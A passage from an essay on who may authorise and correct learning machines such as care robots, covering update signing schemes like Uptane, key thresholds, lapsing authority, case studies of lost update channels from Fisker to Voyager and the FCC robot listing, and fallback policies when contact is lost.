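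The Update Framework's *Security* sets out a more cautious approach, which assumes that attackers will sometimes steal keys. It gives different keys different powers, can require several signatures, and lets trust expire unless someone renews it. Uptane, the version for road vehicles, has four roles:

- Root says which keys count for each role, and can revoke them.
- Targets vouches for the software itself, by listing each file's size and hash.
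- Snapshot says which versions belong together, so that an attacker can't mix parts that don't work with one another.
- Timestamp says whether anything new is available.

A thief with only the Timestamp key therefore can't approve new software. But signatures alone don't prevent a rollback attack, in which someone offers the machine an old file. A file signed three years ago still has a valid signature, even if the manufacturer has since found a dangerous fault in it. To prevent this attack, the machine stores the latest version number it has seen and refuses anything older.

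An attacker can also mount a freeze attack, blocking new versions and repeating old information so that the machine gets no sign that an update exists. The attack becomes detectable if the signed information has an expiry date that the authorising party keeps renewing. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these renewals "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the framework. They work only while someone keeps signing and the machine has a reliable clock. A vehicle whose clock runs far ahead rejects valid updates as expired, as Uptane explains, and a clock that runs far behind lets an attacker replay old ones.

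Uptane also requires each update to be listed in two repositories. People run the image repository and sign the available software images with keys they keep offline. An automated service, the director, chooses which of those images each vehicle should install and signs its choice with online keys. An attacker who takes over the director still can't get a vehicle to install an image that the people never signed, provided the vehicle checks both repositories. Some small computers in cars are too weak to check both and verify only the director's signature, so that attacker could give them malicious software.

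Uptane lets a carmaker require several roles to sign the same image. A care-robot manufacturer could similarly require both its engineers and an assessor to sign each version of a lifting skill. The home could then act as the director and choose which approved version its robots run. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the device-software company Foundries.io, shows a simpler variation in which test builds need one signature and production releases need two.

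None of this shows that the approved behaviour is good. Uptane explicitly does not cover malicious code added to a package before the trusted party signs it, and an honest engineer can sign a bad skill.

The protection against old versions also blocks a useful correction. If the newest version makes the robot rough with residents, the staff will want the previous one, but the robot is designed to refuse it. The manufacturer can release the old behaviour under a new, higher version number, but the home can't because it doesn't have the signing key. To allow local rollback, the manufacturer could sign a list of earlier versions that staff may restore, leaving out any with known security faults.

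### How many keys?

Suppose that over a robot's service life each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With one key, there is a 5% chance that nobody can authorise a change and a 1% chance that a thief can.

Now give keys to three people and require signatures from any two. The scheme locks everyone out only if at least two of the three lose their keys:

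$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

The same calculation with 1% in place of 5% gives the chance that thieves get enough keys. If the scheme requires all three signatures, losing one key is enough to block a change, and the chance of losing at least one is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%.

| Signatures required | Nobody can authorise a change | Thieves can authorise a change |
|---|---|---|
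| The only one | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three | 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three keys makes both theft and lockout less likely than requiring a single key. Requiring all three almost eliminates theft but makes a lockout nearly three times as likely as with one key.

Even experts can lock themselves out by requiring every keyholder to take part. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic society for cryptographers, split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to decrypt the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee lost his part, so the association had to annul the election. Heise's *WTF* suggests that the association had considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself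 out. According to NDTV, any two of the three keys will be enough in future.

The table's figures depend heavily on the keyholders being independent of one another, which is doubtful in practice. If three employees of one manufacturer hold the keys and the company has a 10% chance of closing and losing all of them, the risk of a lockout under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.7% to nearly 11%. If there is a 0.1% chance that a single break-in exposes all three keys, the risk of abuse rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. People also lend each other keys to get work done, so one person can end up supplying both signatures. Three honest signers who read the same misleading test report may all approve a bad update.

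Spreading the keys among the manufacturer, the home and an assessor helps with most of these problems, since the home and the assessor could still act together if the manufacturer closed. But the manufacturer and the assessor could then approve the lifting skill over the home's objection. Requiring the home's signature plus one of the other two would give the home a veto. On the original numbers, this would lower the chance of abuse from 0.03% to about 0.02%, but raise the chance of a lockout from 0.7% to 5.2%, almost entirely because the home might lose its key. One way to reduce that risk is key escrow, which means depositing a spare key with a third party.

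### Narrowing and widening

Anyone responsible for a machine may narrow its authority, but only a named party may widen it. For example, it is reasonable to require two signatures before a robot can lift residents, but nobody should need two signatures to stop it when it is about to drop someone. A resident may break a hip if a nurse wrongly permits the robot to lift, whereas if she wrongly bars it, a carer has to do the work until someone reverses the decision.

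To apply the rule, engineers need to know which changes count as narrowing. Shajari gives a precise definition. Authority $A$ is no wider than authority $B$ if it is no more permissive in any respect, which implies that every action $A$ permits is also one that $B$ permits:

$$\{q : q \text{ is permitted under } A\} \subseteq \{q : q \text{ is permitted under } B\}$$

Many changes are narrower in one respect and wider in another. Suppose a manager halves the robot's top speed but lets it work at night. The change adds a permission, so it needs the named party's approval, even if the manager thinks of it as a precaution.

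However, the definition compares only permissions, and a machine with fewer permissions can do more harm. Forbidding a heart implant to deliver shocks could kill the patient. A driverless car that limits itself to 30 km/h on a motorway may cause a collision. If the home bars its robot from bedrooms after a privacy complaint, the robot won't find a resident who falls there at night. Attackers can also use narrowing. Uptane's list of attackers' possible goals includes stopping updates and disabling a vehicle, as well as taking control of it.

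Harmless-looking restrictions can also accumulate. If there is a 2% chance each month that someone removes a useful function by mistake, and nobody can restore it, the robot has about a 70% chance of losing at least one within five years.

The rule therefore needs exceptions. Before release, the manufacturer and the home could list the functions that people depend on, such as the drinks round. Staff could still switch off a listed function, but the software would prompt them to name the person taking over. For an implant, the patient's clinician might have to approve any restriction that removed basic treatment. If a machine is safe when stationary, anyone nearby should still be able to use its emergency stop, because a nurse can't look for an authorised colleague while the robot is crushing someone's hand.

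Temporary restrictions are another option. A nurse could ban lifting for 24 hours, after which the permission would return unless the manager extended the ban. Restoring the permission counts as a widening, so the named party would have to agree to this arrangement in advance. An automatic return would also be dangerous if the manager were away and hadn't seen the nurse's report.

### Authority that lapses after learning

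So far, a permission has lasted until somebody changed it. Two proposals from 2026 would instead make continued authority depend on current evidence, because a machine that keeps learning may no longer be the one somebody approved. Neither proposal is law or an established standard.

ARC is an unreviewed preprint from Wybe Labs, a company that also created two of ARC's three layers. The layer that authorises work on site limits each permission to one robot, one type of task and one place. It also limits autonomy according to how the robot learns.

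| Learning mode | How behaviour may change | Highest level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| LM0 | It stays frozen | A4, limited high autonomy |
| LM1 | Through gated updates | A4 |
| LM2 | Through learning on site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| LM3 | Through learning across a fleet | A2, supervised autonomy, unless each site gates the changes |

The type of contact sets a separate limit. Physical assistance can't go above A2 and always needs live supervision, so however well the robot had learned the movement, it could help the resident out of her chair only while a person supervised.

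Permissions start as provisional. To earn conditional autonomy for work near residents in an institution, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time, and no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss. If the robot later fails the conditions for keeping its permission, the system automatically suspends the permission and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level. The robot loses the permission altogether after an injury that needs treatment.

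Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds, and the limit of one intervention in 400 hours looks weak. Assuming interventions occur independently, a robot exactly at the limit fails about a quarter of the time. A robot that needs interventions at twice the permitted rate has about a 41% chance of passing, and one at four times the rate has a 9% chance. Learning weakens the evidence further. At eight hours a day, the 400 hours take 50 days, and Eide and Holt say that a robot learning on site is "genuinely different" after a month, so some of the evidence would come from behaviour the robot no longer has.

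Shajari's proposal concerns software agents and doesn't fix a number of hours. A principal, the person or organisation that delegates the work, sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. Below that ceiling, its authority depends on which claims the evidence currently supports. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ describes the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the robot passed its lifting tests on a hard floor, and the home then lays carpet. The results are still valid, in that nobody faked them and they haven't expired, but they no longer apply. The robot would lose permission to lift until someone had tested it on carpet. Learning can have the same effect. If a new skill changes how the robot balances, its earlier authority doesn't automatically survive.

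Each change in authority also gets a new number, called an epoch, so that approvals from before the change can't be used. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the final check, the software rejects it and requires a new approval.

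Under this scheme, one decision sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and evidence raises or lowers that authority beneath it. Qin and colleagues instead require a signature for every widening. A robot that had slowed down because of worn brakes could speed up again once a technician's test showed that the new brakes worked. The technician would in practice be authorising the increase, since a careless test could raise the robot's speed as effectively as a signature.

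Shajari tested the scheme only on simulated trading, which provides little evidence about how it would work on robots. The scheme also depends on a person or machine reporting each relevant change. If the carpet went unreported, the old test results would still count.

### When approval becomes routine

A robot that learns every night could need new evidence or a new approval every morning. Qin and colleagues warn that too many requests turn signing into a formality. They leave open how many requests a person can handle and who should oversee the person with the key.

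Some invented numbers show how quickly the problem could arise. A chain of care homes has 40 robots, and each asks for three new permissions a week. A proper review takes ten minutes, so the 120 weekly requests need 20 hours. The manager has two hours, or one minute per request. Suppose 1 request in 500 is harmful, or about 12 a year. If a careful review catches 90% of these and a hurried one catches 20%, the hurried manager lets through about ten a year instead of one. Almost every request she approves turns out fine, so her experience gives her little reason to slow down.

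Qin and colleagues suggest tiered approval, with a lighter sign-off for routine requests within already approved limits. If 95% of the chain's requests qualify and an automatic check handles them, the manager has six left each week and can review them all properly in an hour. If half of the harmful requests are among the routine ones and the automatic check catches half of those, about four a year get through in total, which is much better than ten. The result depends on how well the chain separates routine requests from new ones. A request to lift a resident from a lower chair might look routine, although it puts much more strain on her hip.

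The chain could also test whether its manager still reads the requests by occasionally adding a fake harmful one, which would change nothing on any robot if she approved it. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans and recording which ones the screeners miss. If the manager approved several fake requests in a row, the chain would need to send her fewer requests or give her more time.

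## How do machines lose their authorised update channel?

How a machine loses its update channel largely determines who can reopen it. If the maker fails, a bankruptcy court may decide who gets the servers and software. A repair usually restores a broken connection. A government can close a working channel, and can reopen it with a two-page notice. A less visible loss occurs when updates still arrive but owners have good reason not to trust them.

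### The maker fails

Fisker, a Californian carmaker, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, about a year after the first deliveries of its electric SUV, the Ocean. The cars still drove but depended heavily on updates. That month, Fisker recalled thousands of Oceans because a software fault could cut power to the wheels, and the remedy was an over-the-air update. US regulators were also investigating complaints that the automatic emergency brakes had come on with nothing in the way. A garage that can replace brake pads still can't rewrite or retrain the software that controls automatic braking.

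American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, agreed to buy more than 3,000 unsold Fisker Oceans for about $46 million. In October 2024 it told the bankruptcy court that Fisker had only just disclosed that it could not move the cars' data from Fisker's servers to one that American Lease controlled. American Lease would have owned the cars with no way to update them. In a settlement, American Lease agreed to pay a further $2.5 million for access to the source code and the cloud service.

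Private owners formed the Fisker Owners Association, which organised parts and looked for ways to keep the software working. They were in a weaker position than American Lease, which could spread $2.5 million over 3,000 cars, or about $800 a car. Keeping a server and its code running costs nearly as much for one car as for a thousand.

Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an investor had pulled out. The $799 robot could not talk without Embodied's servers, and the company told customers it could not offer refunds. Children who had grown attached to the robot probably lost the most, and Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain what was happening.

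OpenMoxie could keep Moxie robots working because Embodied sent a final update through its own channel. The update let a robot connect to a different server, and OpenMoxie turned a computer in the owner's home into that server. Owners whose robots missed the update before the official servers closed had no easy way to make the switch. OpenMoxie uses an outside company's language model for conversation, so the robot may talk differently whenever that company changes the model, and parents have taken over checking that the conversation suits a child. A successor company later took over Moxie, but that company has also closed.

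An implant is much harder to give up than a talking robot. Second Sight, also in California, made the Argus II, which gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor that the patient wore, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. These produced flashes of light that patients learned to interpret. More than 350 people had received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020, when it was close to collapse.

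Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 on what this meant for patients. Jeroen Perk, in the Netherlands, broke his processor in November 2020, and the company had no replacement. The electrodes in his eye were intact, but he could not use them until he got a spare processor through doctors who had worked with the implant. Another patient, Ross Doerr, had trouble getting information from the company when his doctors wanted an MRI scan, which can be dangerous for people with some implants.

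Perk needed a part, and Doerr needed someone who knew how the device would behave in a scanner; neither needed new software. Second Sight merged with another company in 2022 rather than formally disappearing. A maker can therefore stop supporting a machine long before the company closes, much as Belkin did with its smart plugs.

### The connection breaks

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut affecting about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, blocking traffic at several junctions. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

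The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote employees to confirm their assessment of the situation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came too slowly.

A queue like this grows quickly once requests outnumber answers. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer $\mu$, where $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ minutes is

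$$(\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

As an invented example, suppose 90 requests from cars arrive each minute and the staff can answer 60. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for an answer. The staff could have handled two-thirds of the requests indefinitely, but cars that stop while they wait block others, which may then need help too.

In San Francisco, remote help failed, but Waymo could still send its cars new software and used that channel for the repair. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out, and that it was revising confirmation rules from its early days to suit a larger fleet. Manheim and Homewood had described the same weakness, in which a car waits for instructions that no one may be there to give.

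Designers need to give a car something safe to do within seconds when it can't get an answer, but a car that can't get an update may be fine for months unless its existing behaviour is dangerous.

In 2023, NASA lost its update channel to Voyager 2, a space probe nearly 20 billion kilometres away, for two weeks. On 21 July it sent commands that accidentally turned the probe's antenna two degrees away from Earth. Voyager 2 stayed on course but could no longer send data or receive normal commands. Engineers used a powerful transmitter in Australia to send a correction, and full contact returned on 4 August. Because nobody could reach the probe to repair it, it also needed a way to restore the channel itself. Its engineers had programmed it to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October if the correction failed.

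### The law closes it

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and nothing on the list can get a new authorisation. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list, as the law required once the agencies had made their determination.

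According to the National Law Review, the definition is broad, covering machines that move on the ground at a distance from their operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any dock. They must also have a sensor, a connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or perception. That software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that it explicitly includes "AI or machine-learning model weights". An FCC official confirmed that robot vacuums are covered. Drones have their own entry on the list, while road vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots are exempt. A foreign-made care-home robot would therefore be covered unless it counted as a medical device.

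The rule mentions weights but mostly doesn't control learned behaviour. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. A robot counts as domestic if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A robot that meets these conditions is not covered even if a company abroad trained its weights, and one built abroad is covered even if all its learned behaviour comes from California. The origin of the software matters only when a manufacturer asks for an exemption.

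Those exemptions, called conditional approvals, come from the Pentagon. Applicants must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the first approvals, in September 2026, went to four Husqvarna robotic lawn mowers.

The restrictions on sale apply only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using robots they have bought, according to the agency's fact sheet (FCC, 2026). But the listing would still have affected those older robots, because since December 2025 FCC rules have excluded equipment on the Covered List from the usual procedures for changing an authorised product. According to Sidley, even a security patch for an existing robot would have been illegal without further action.

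The FCC took that action on the same day. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets existing robots receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that keep the devices working, such as security patches and changes for compatibility with other operating systems. The waiver covers minor changes, which generally need no filing, and a class of larger changes for which the manufacturer must submit test results.

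The waiver applies less clearly to new learned behaviour. A speech recogniser retrained to understand a resident's weaker voice would keep the care-home robot working, so it seems to qualify. Teaching the robot to lift her out of a chair is harder to describe as preventing harm or maintaining existing functions. The manufacturer might reply that the FCC's rules on changes concern the characteristics reported for authorisation, and that a new skill doesn't alter them. The notice also doesn't address robots that learn in the field. If a robot changes its own weights, nobody has sent it an update, and it is uncertain whether the FCC would treat this as a change that needs permission.

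The waiver lasts about 29 months, but many robots will probably run for much longer. The FCC may well extend it. DroneXL (2026) reports that the FCC extended similar waivers for drones and routers from early 2027 to 2029. The Commission has also proposed writing some of these waivers into its permanent rules, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Until it does, makers of existing robots can't promise customers legal updates after 2028. Existing authorisations may not be permanent either. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone maker DJI, which is suing over its listing, told a court that the FCC had revoked authorisations for 14 of its existing products.

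The general waiver doesn't allow changes to hardware. If the supplier of a robot's camera stops making it, the manufacturer may have to fit a different one, which requires separate permission. The chipmaker Intel obtained the first such permission for robots on 22 October 2026. Infobae's *Intel obtuvo una excepción para seguir usando robots extranjeros en sus plantas* (2026) reports that Intel had applied six days earlier. It wanted to keep maintaining the automated vehicles that carry materials around its American factories, mostly along fixed routes. Intel wasn't sure the listing covered these vehicles, so it applied as a precaution.

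Intel's vehicles still worked, and their suppliers could still service them. According to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* (2026), Intel has used such vehicles for two decades. The company argued that no suitable American replacements existed and, according to Tom's Hardware, warned that switching to a domestic supplier would take years. The FCC agreed to allow changes to software, firmware and hardware for one year. Legal 500 notes that this was the first hardware waiver specifically for equipment already in use, as earlier ones had helped manufacturers keep producing an existing model. It also notes that the nature of the hardware changes is confidential, so other owners can't easily tell whether they would qualify. A care home would find it harder than a large chipmaker to argue that the national economy depends on its robots.

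The government's reasons for the listing are mainly security concerns. According to the determination quoted by the FCC, attackers could use connected robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The National Law Review describes three incidents that the government cited. In early 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of reportedly about 7,000 household robots. In September 2025, an exploit that reportedly affected robots made by the Chinese company Unitree let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby. An April 2025 report identified a possible pre-installed back door in a four-legged robot.

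FindLaw identifies the household robots as DJI Romo vacuums and says that a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, discovered the access by accident and reported it. The National Law Review places the robots in American homes in one passage and in homes worldwide in another, so the figure of 7,000 does not reliably show how many Americans were exposed.

Supporters of the listing also want to act before foreign robots become common. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* (2026) compares these robots to the foreign telecoms equipment that became deeply embedded in communications networks, and welcomes the protected market that the rule gives American manufacturers. Critics object to this protection. China called the measure protectionist; it has about 85% of the market for humanoid robots, according to Fortune's *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025*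 (2026). Gizmodo's *Trump's Robot Vacuum Ban Sucks for Everyone* (2026) criticises the ban for focusing on manufacturing instead of security. Infobae cites a projection by the consultancy IDC that the rule could cut American companies' expected 2030 revenue from humanoid robots by 58%.

The critics are right that the cost of a robot's components reveals little about its security. An American company could also make the kind of mistake behind the Romo vulnerability, and a security test would have been a more direct way to look for it. The government's better argument is that whoever controls the update channel can change every robot connected to it, so testing today's version can't show whether next year's will be secure. But the listing leaves the same manufacturers in control of the channel for every robot already in use, and the waiver lets them keep using it. The FCC had little choice,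 because cutting off updates would have left known vulnerabilities unpatched in people's homes. The listing therefore limits how many more of these robots Americans will buy, but doesn't make the existing ones much safer.

### Updates arrive but cannot be trusted

None of the three incidents the government cited was a harmful update from a manufacturer. But an update can do serious damage without hostile intent, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's software protects computers from attacks and receives frequent updates about new threats. That morning the company sent out a file whose instructions referred to 21 inputs, although the software on each computer supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

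CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Checking the file's origin would not have prevented the crashes, because the file came from CrowdStrike.

The faulty update also blocked the channel that would have delivered the fix. CrowdStrike's software loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file, often by hand at each machine. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key. It took ten days for about 99% of the affected software to come back online.

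These were ordinary computers, many of them in offices with technical staff. A bad update to 8.5 million home robots would leave most of them in places with no technician. The speed of the channel made the accident worse, because nearly every computer received the file before anyone had seen its effects. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one computer in 100 and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed only about 85,000 machines. The company has since begun to release such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. With staged releases, the last customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

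After a bad update, an owner may block all updates. This is sensible for a day or two, but if the owner never reconnects, the machine loses its update channel. Drift and undiscovered security faults then accumulate, just as they would if the maker had closed.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the machine was in fair condition when the trouble began. Fisker's cars could drive, Moxie's motors worked and Perk's electrodes were intact. People lost something outside the machine, such as a server, a spare part, a prompt answer or legal permission. Recovery was easiest when somebody had prepared for it or still had the power to make a change. Embodied sent a last update, NASA had programmed regular resets years earlier, and Waymo and the FCC could correct the problem themselves. Fisker's owners and the Argus II patients had neither advantage, so they relied mainly on one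 another and on doctors.

The people who stepped in mostly restored old behaviour. OpenMoxie kept a robot talking, and a spare processor brought back the vision Perk had before. American Lease obtained source code, which could in principle support improvements, but a car-leasing company is not set up to develop and test a new emergency braking system.

As far as is known, learning in the field played no part in any of the harm. Waymo trains its driving software centrally and sends it out in releases, Intel's vehicles mostly follow set routes, and CrowdStrike's mistake was in a file its engineers sent out. With the Argus II, the patients did the learning as they worked out what the flashes meant. The FCC's definition could include robots that learn after sale, but none of the incidents behind the listing involved such learning.

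This doesn't show that field learning is safe when the channel is gone. Few machines on the market learn on their own and retain what they learn, so few such machines could have lost their update channel so far. The best-known cases are also those where something stopped abruptly in front of its owner, often because it depended on a server. A robot that kept working but slowly learned to skip a resident's noon drink would be much less likely to make the news or be recognised as a case of this kind.

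## What should a machine do when no authorised correction can reach it?

When messages from the authorising party stop arriving, nothing shows at first whether the connection will be back in an hour or the maker has gone for good. The length of the silence gives some indication. Suppose ordinary outages last two days on average, with exponentially distributed lengths (so an outage that has already lasted a week is no likelier to end tomorrow than a new one), and one loss of contact in 100 is permanent. After $t$ days of silence, the chance that the loss is permanent is

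$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-t/2}}$$

or about 3% after two days, 25% after a week and 92% after a fortnight. A response that suits the first day may therefore be a poor one by the third week.

Designers can have the machine stop, keep operating without learning, continue with reduced authority, keep learning inside fixed limits, or accept correction from someone nearby. They can also have it switch from one of these policies to another as the loss of contact continues.

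### Stopping

Stopping protects against any mistakes the machine might make later, including those caused by undiscovered faults. It suits a warehouse robot, because people can carry the boxes for a while. But a robot that simply cuts its motors may drop a crate or block a fire door. Under Eide and Holt's ARC proposal, a robot that meets any exception secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and then waits for help. If the home or warehouse has no responsible person left, the robot waits indefinitely.

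A policy of stopping whenever the connection is lost fails when the machine's work keeps somebody alive. A patient whose heart barely beats on its own may die within minutes if a pacemaker stops, and an airliner can't stop in mid-air. The policy also means that an attacker able to jam the connection could halt a whole fleet.

Automated cars are an intermediate case. When such a car can't continue a trip, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, essentially defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull onto the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be high.

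Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend. A driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so she needs $45 + 75 = 120$ metres to stop. If the bend hides the stopped car until she is 100 metres away, she hits it at about 56 km/h. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, just as Waymo's taxis blocked other traffic during the San Francisco power cut.

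Moving to a safer place can also do harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, and staying there would have been much safer. Instead, its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

### Continuing frozen or with reduced authority

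A machine that keeps working with its learning frozen does its job the way its engineers tested. This protects the people who depend on it and rules out new learned faults. Drift will usually be too small to matter during an outage of a few days, but it may matter over several years. A frozen machine also keeps any fault discovered after the correction channel closes. If engineers at another company find that the same model sometimes misjudges the height of a bed, the care home can read the warning but can't install a fix.

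A machine with reduced authority keeps doing the work people need most and gives up the riskiest. The care-home robot might go on offering drinks but stop helping people out of chairs. Similarly, many pacemakers fall back to basic pacing when their main software fails, at a set rate that doesn't adjust to exercise. This only works if the reduced mode is safe. Small drones that lose their radio link, for example, often fly back to their takeoff point and may hit a crane on the way if they can't detect it.

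A less obvious disadvantage of partial service is that a robot that can still do half its duties may stay in use for years without anyone deciding whether to keep it. If it stopped working completely, the home would have to find a replacement.

### Learning on, or taking correction from someone nearby

Continuing to learn protects against drift and may let the machine regain lost performance without help. It fails where the safety limits don't cover the hazard. For example, the robot that learned to skip the noon drinks would have stayed within almost any safety limits.

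Two research trends make this policy more practical. Nguyen and colleagues find that learning robots increasingly store changes in small, reversible modules instead of altering their main weights, so staff could remove a bad module and leave the rest of the robot as released. They also find that world models are gradually replacing people in checking updates. A robot could run such a check after its maker had closed, although the check would become less reliable as the robot wore down.

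Correction by a local party lets someone who can see what is going wrong decide what to do. It is no use where nobody is present, and dangerous where the person is mistaken or an impostor. An attacker could jam the connection to make the machine accept local commands, then pose as a technician. The Aerospace Corporation's *Robust Fault Management* (2022) warns of a similar weakness in spacecraft, where a safe mode that bypasses encryption could let an attacker in. A loss of contact should therefore not give anyone new powers over the machine. If the maker wants a nurse to be able to pause learning or restore an earlier version, it should give her that power, and a way to prove who she is, before anything goes wrong.

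### What spacecraft engineers do

Spacecraft engineers have the longest experience of machines that nobody can visit. They usually handle a serious fault with safe mode, or "safing", which NASA's *Fault Protection* describes as a general-purpose response that puts the craft into a safe state. Typically the craft shuts down its instruments and other non-essential equipment, keeps its solar panels towards the Sun if it has any, and waits in a predictable, low-power condition while engineers on Earth work out what happened.

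Safe mode would not help if the receiver had failed, because the craft would wait for instructions it couldn't receive. Many spacecraft therefore carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If it runs out, the software responds as if something on board is broken and tries alternatives, such as a spare receiver or another antenna. The timer works without identifying the fault, but it can also run out when nothing is wrong. In April 1978, Voyager 2's timer switched it to its other receiver because controllers had sent no commands for a week. That receiver turned out to be unable to follow changes in a signal's frequency, and the original receiver soon failed completely.

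NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, then prepared for a permanent loss of command. According to *Voyager 2’s mission, should it choose to accept it…*, JPL loaded a sequence that would collect and transmit some results from Jupiter and Saturn without further commands. The craft's memory was so small that the sequence left out pictures of Jupiter to save room for Saturn, and it omitted Uranus and Neptune altogether. Engineers did find a way to keep sending commands, and Voyager 2 visited both planets. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* describes a similar, later sequence, the Backup Mission Load, which would keep data coming if the project lost the ability to command the craft. In effect, the Voyager team chose to let the craft continue a reduced mission on fixed instructions if the loss was permanent.

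In 2023, a wrong command turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. The craft had another precaution, a scheduled realignment, which was 86 days away and should have restored contact if nothing else did. In the meantime, controllers could try sending a command, though FOX 10 Phoenix's *NASA loses, regains contact with Voyager 2 probe after sending wrong command* reported that they doubted it would get through. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) explains that they had to wait 37 hours to find out, since a signal takes 18.5 hours each way. The command worked and ended the outage after two weeks, which DW reports was believed to be the longest NASA had gone without hearing from the craft.

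Automatic recovery sometimes fails. In 1979, Voyager 1 turned away from Earth to fire its thrusters, and a program was supposed to turn it back. JPL's *Radio Contact with Voyager 1 Lost* (1979) reported that this apparently hadn't happened. In October 2024, Voyager 1's protective software seems to have caused a loss of contact by shutting off the main transmitter. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* reports that engineers regained contact through a weaker transmitter that nobody had used since 1981.

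NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes another mission, which ended when the craft's thrusters kept firing past their intended stop. Engineers had written a patch for a defective countdown timer but left it out when they sent new software to the craft. They had also planned an independent "watchdog" timer that would have cut off the thrusters, but never built it because resources were short.

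Several of these lessons apply to learning machines. The timer and the recovery routine, like a runtime monitor, should be out of the learned part's reach. They also need occasional use, because a routine that has never run may fail when needed.

JPL's way of testing risky changes may be the most useful to copy. When engineers had to switch Voyager 1 to backup equipment that they hadn't tested since 1980, a mistake could have pointed the antenna the wrong way and cut off contact. JPL's *Record Set for Most Distant Spacecraft Maintenance* says that they programmed the craft to switch temporarily and then return automatically to the original system. A care-home robot could similarly drop each learned change after three days unless a carer confirms that the robot still works properly, so it would return to its old behaviour even if nobody was paying attention. But a carer might confirm a change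 whose harm takes longer than three days to show.

Other parts of the spacecraft experience don't carry over well. A craft coasting through space can usually wait for weeks without hurting anyone, but a resident can't wait that long for a drink. Safe mode also assumes that a team of experts will eventually respond. Engineers on Earth changed Voyager's behaviour over the decades, so its long life is evidence for keeping an update channel open, but it is little evidence about machines that teach themselves.

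### Permission that runs out

A timer can also limit a machine's authority. The authorising party signs a permission for, say, a week, and keeps renewing it as long as it is satisfied with the machine. If the renewals stop, the permission lapses and the machine falls back to whatever its designers chose, such as stopping or giving up one function. The permission therefore ends even if the channel is down and an order withdrawing it cannot reach the machine.

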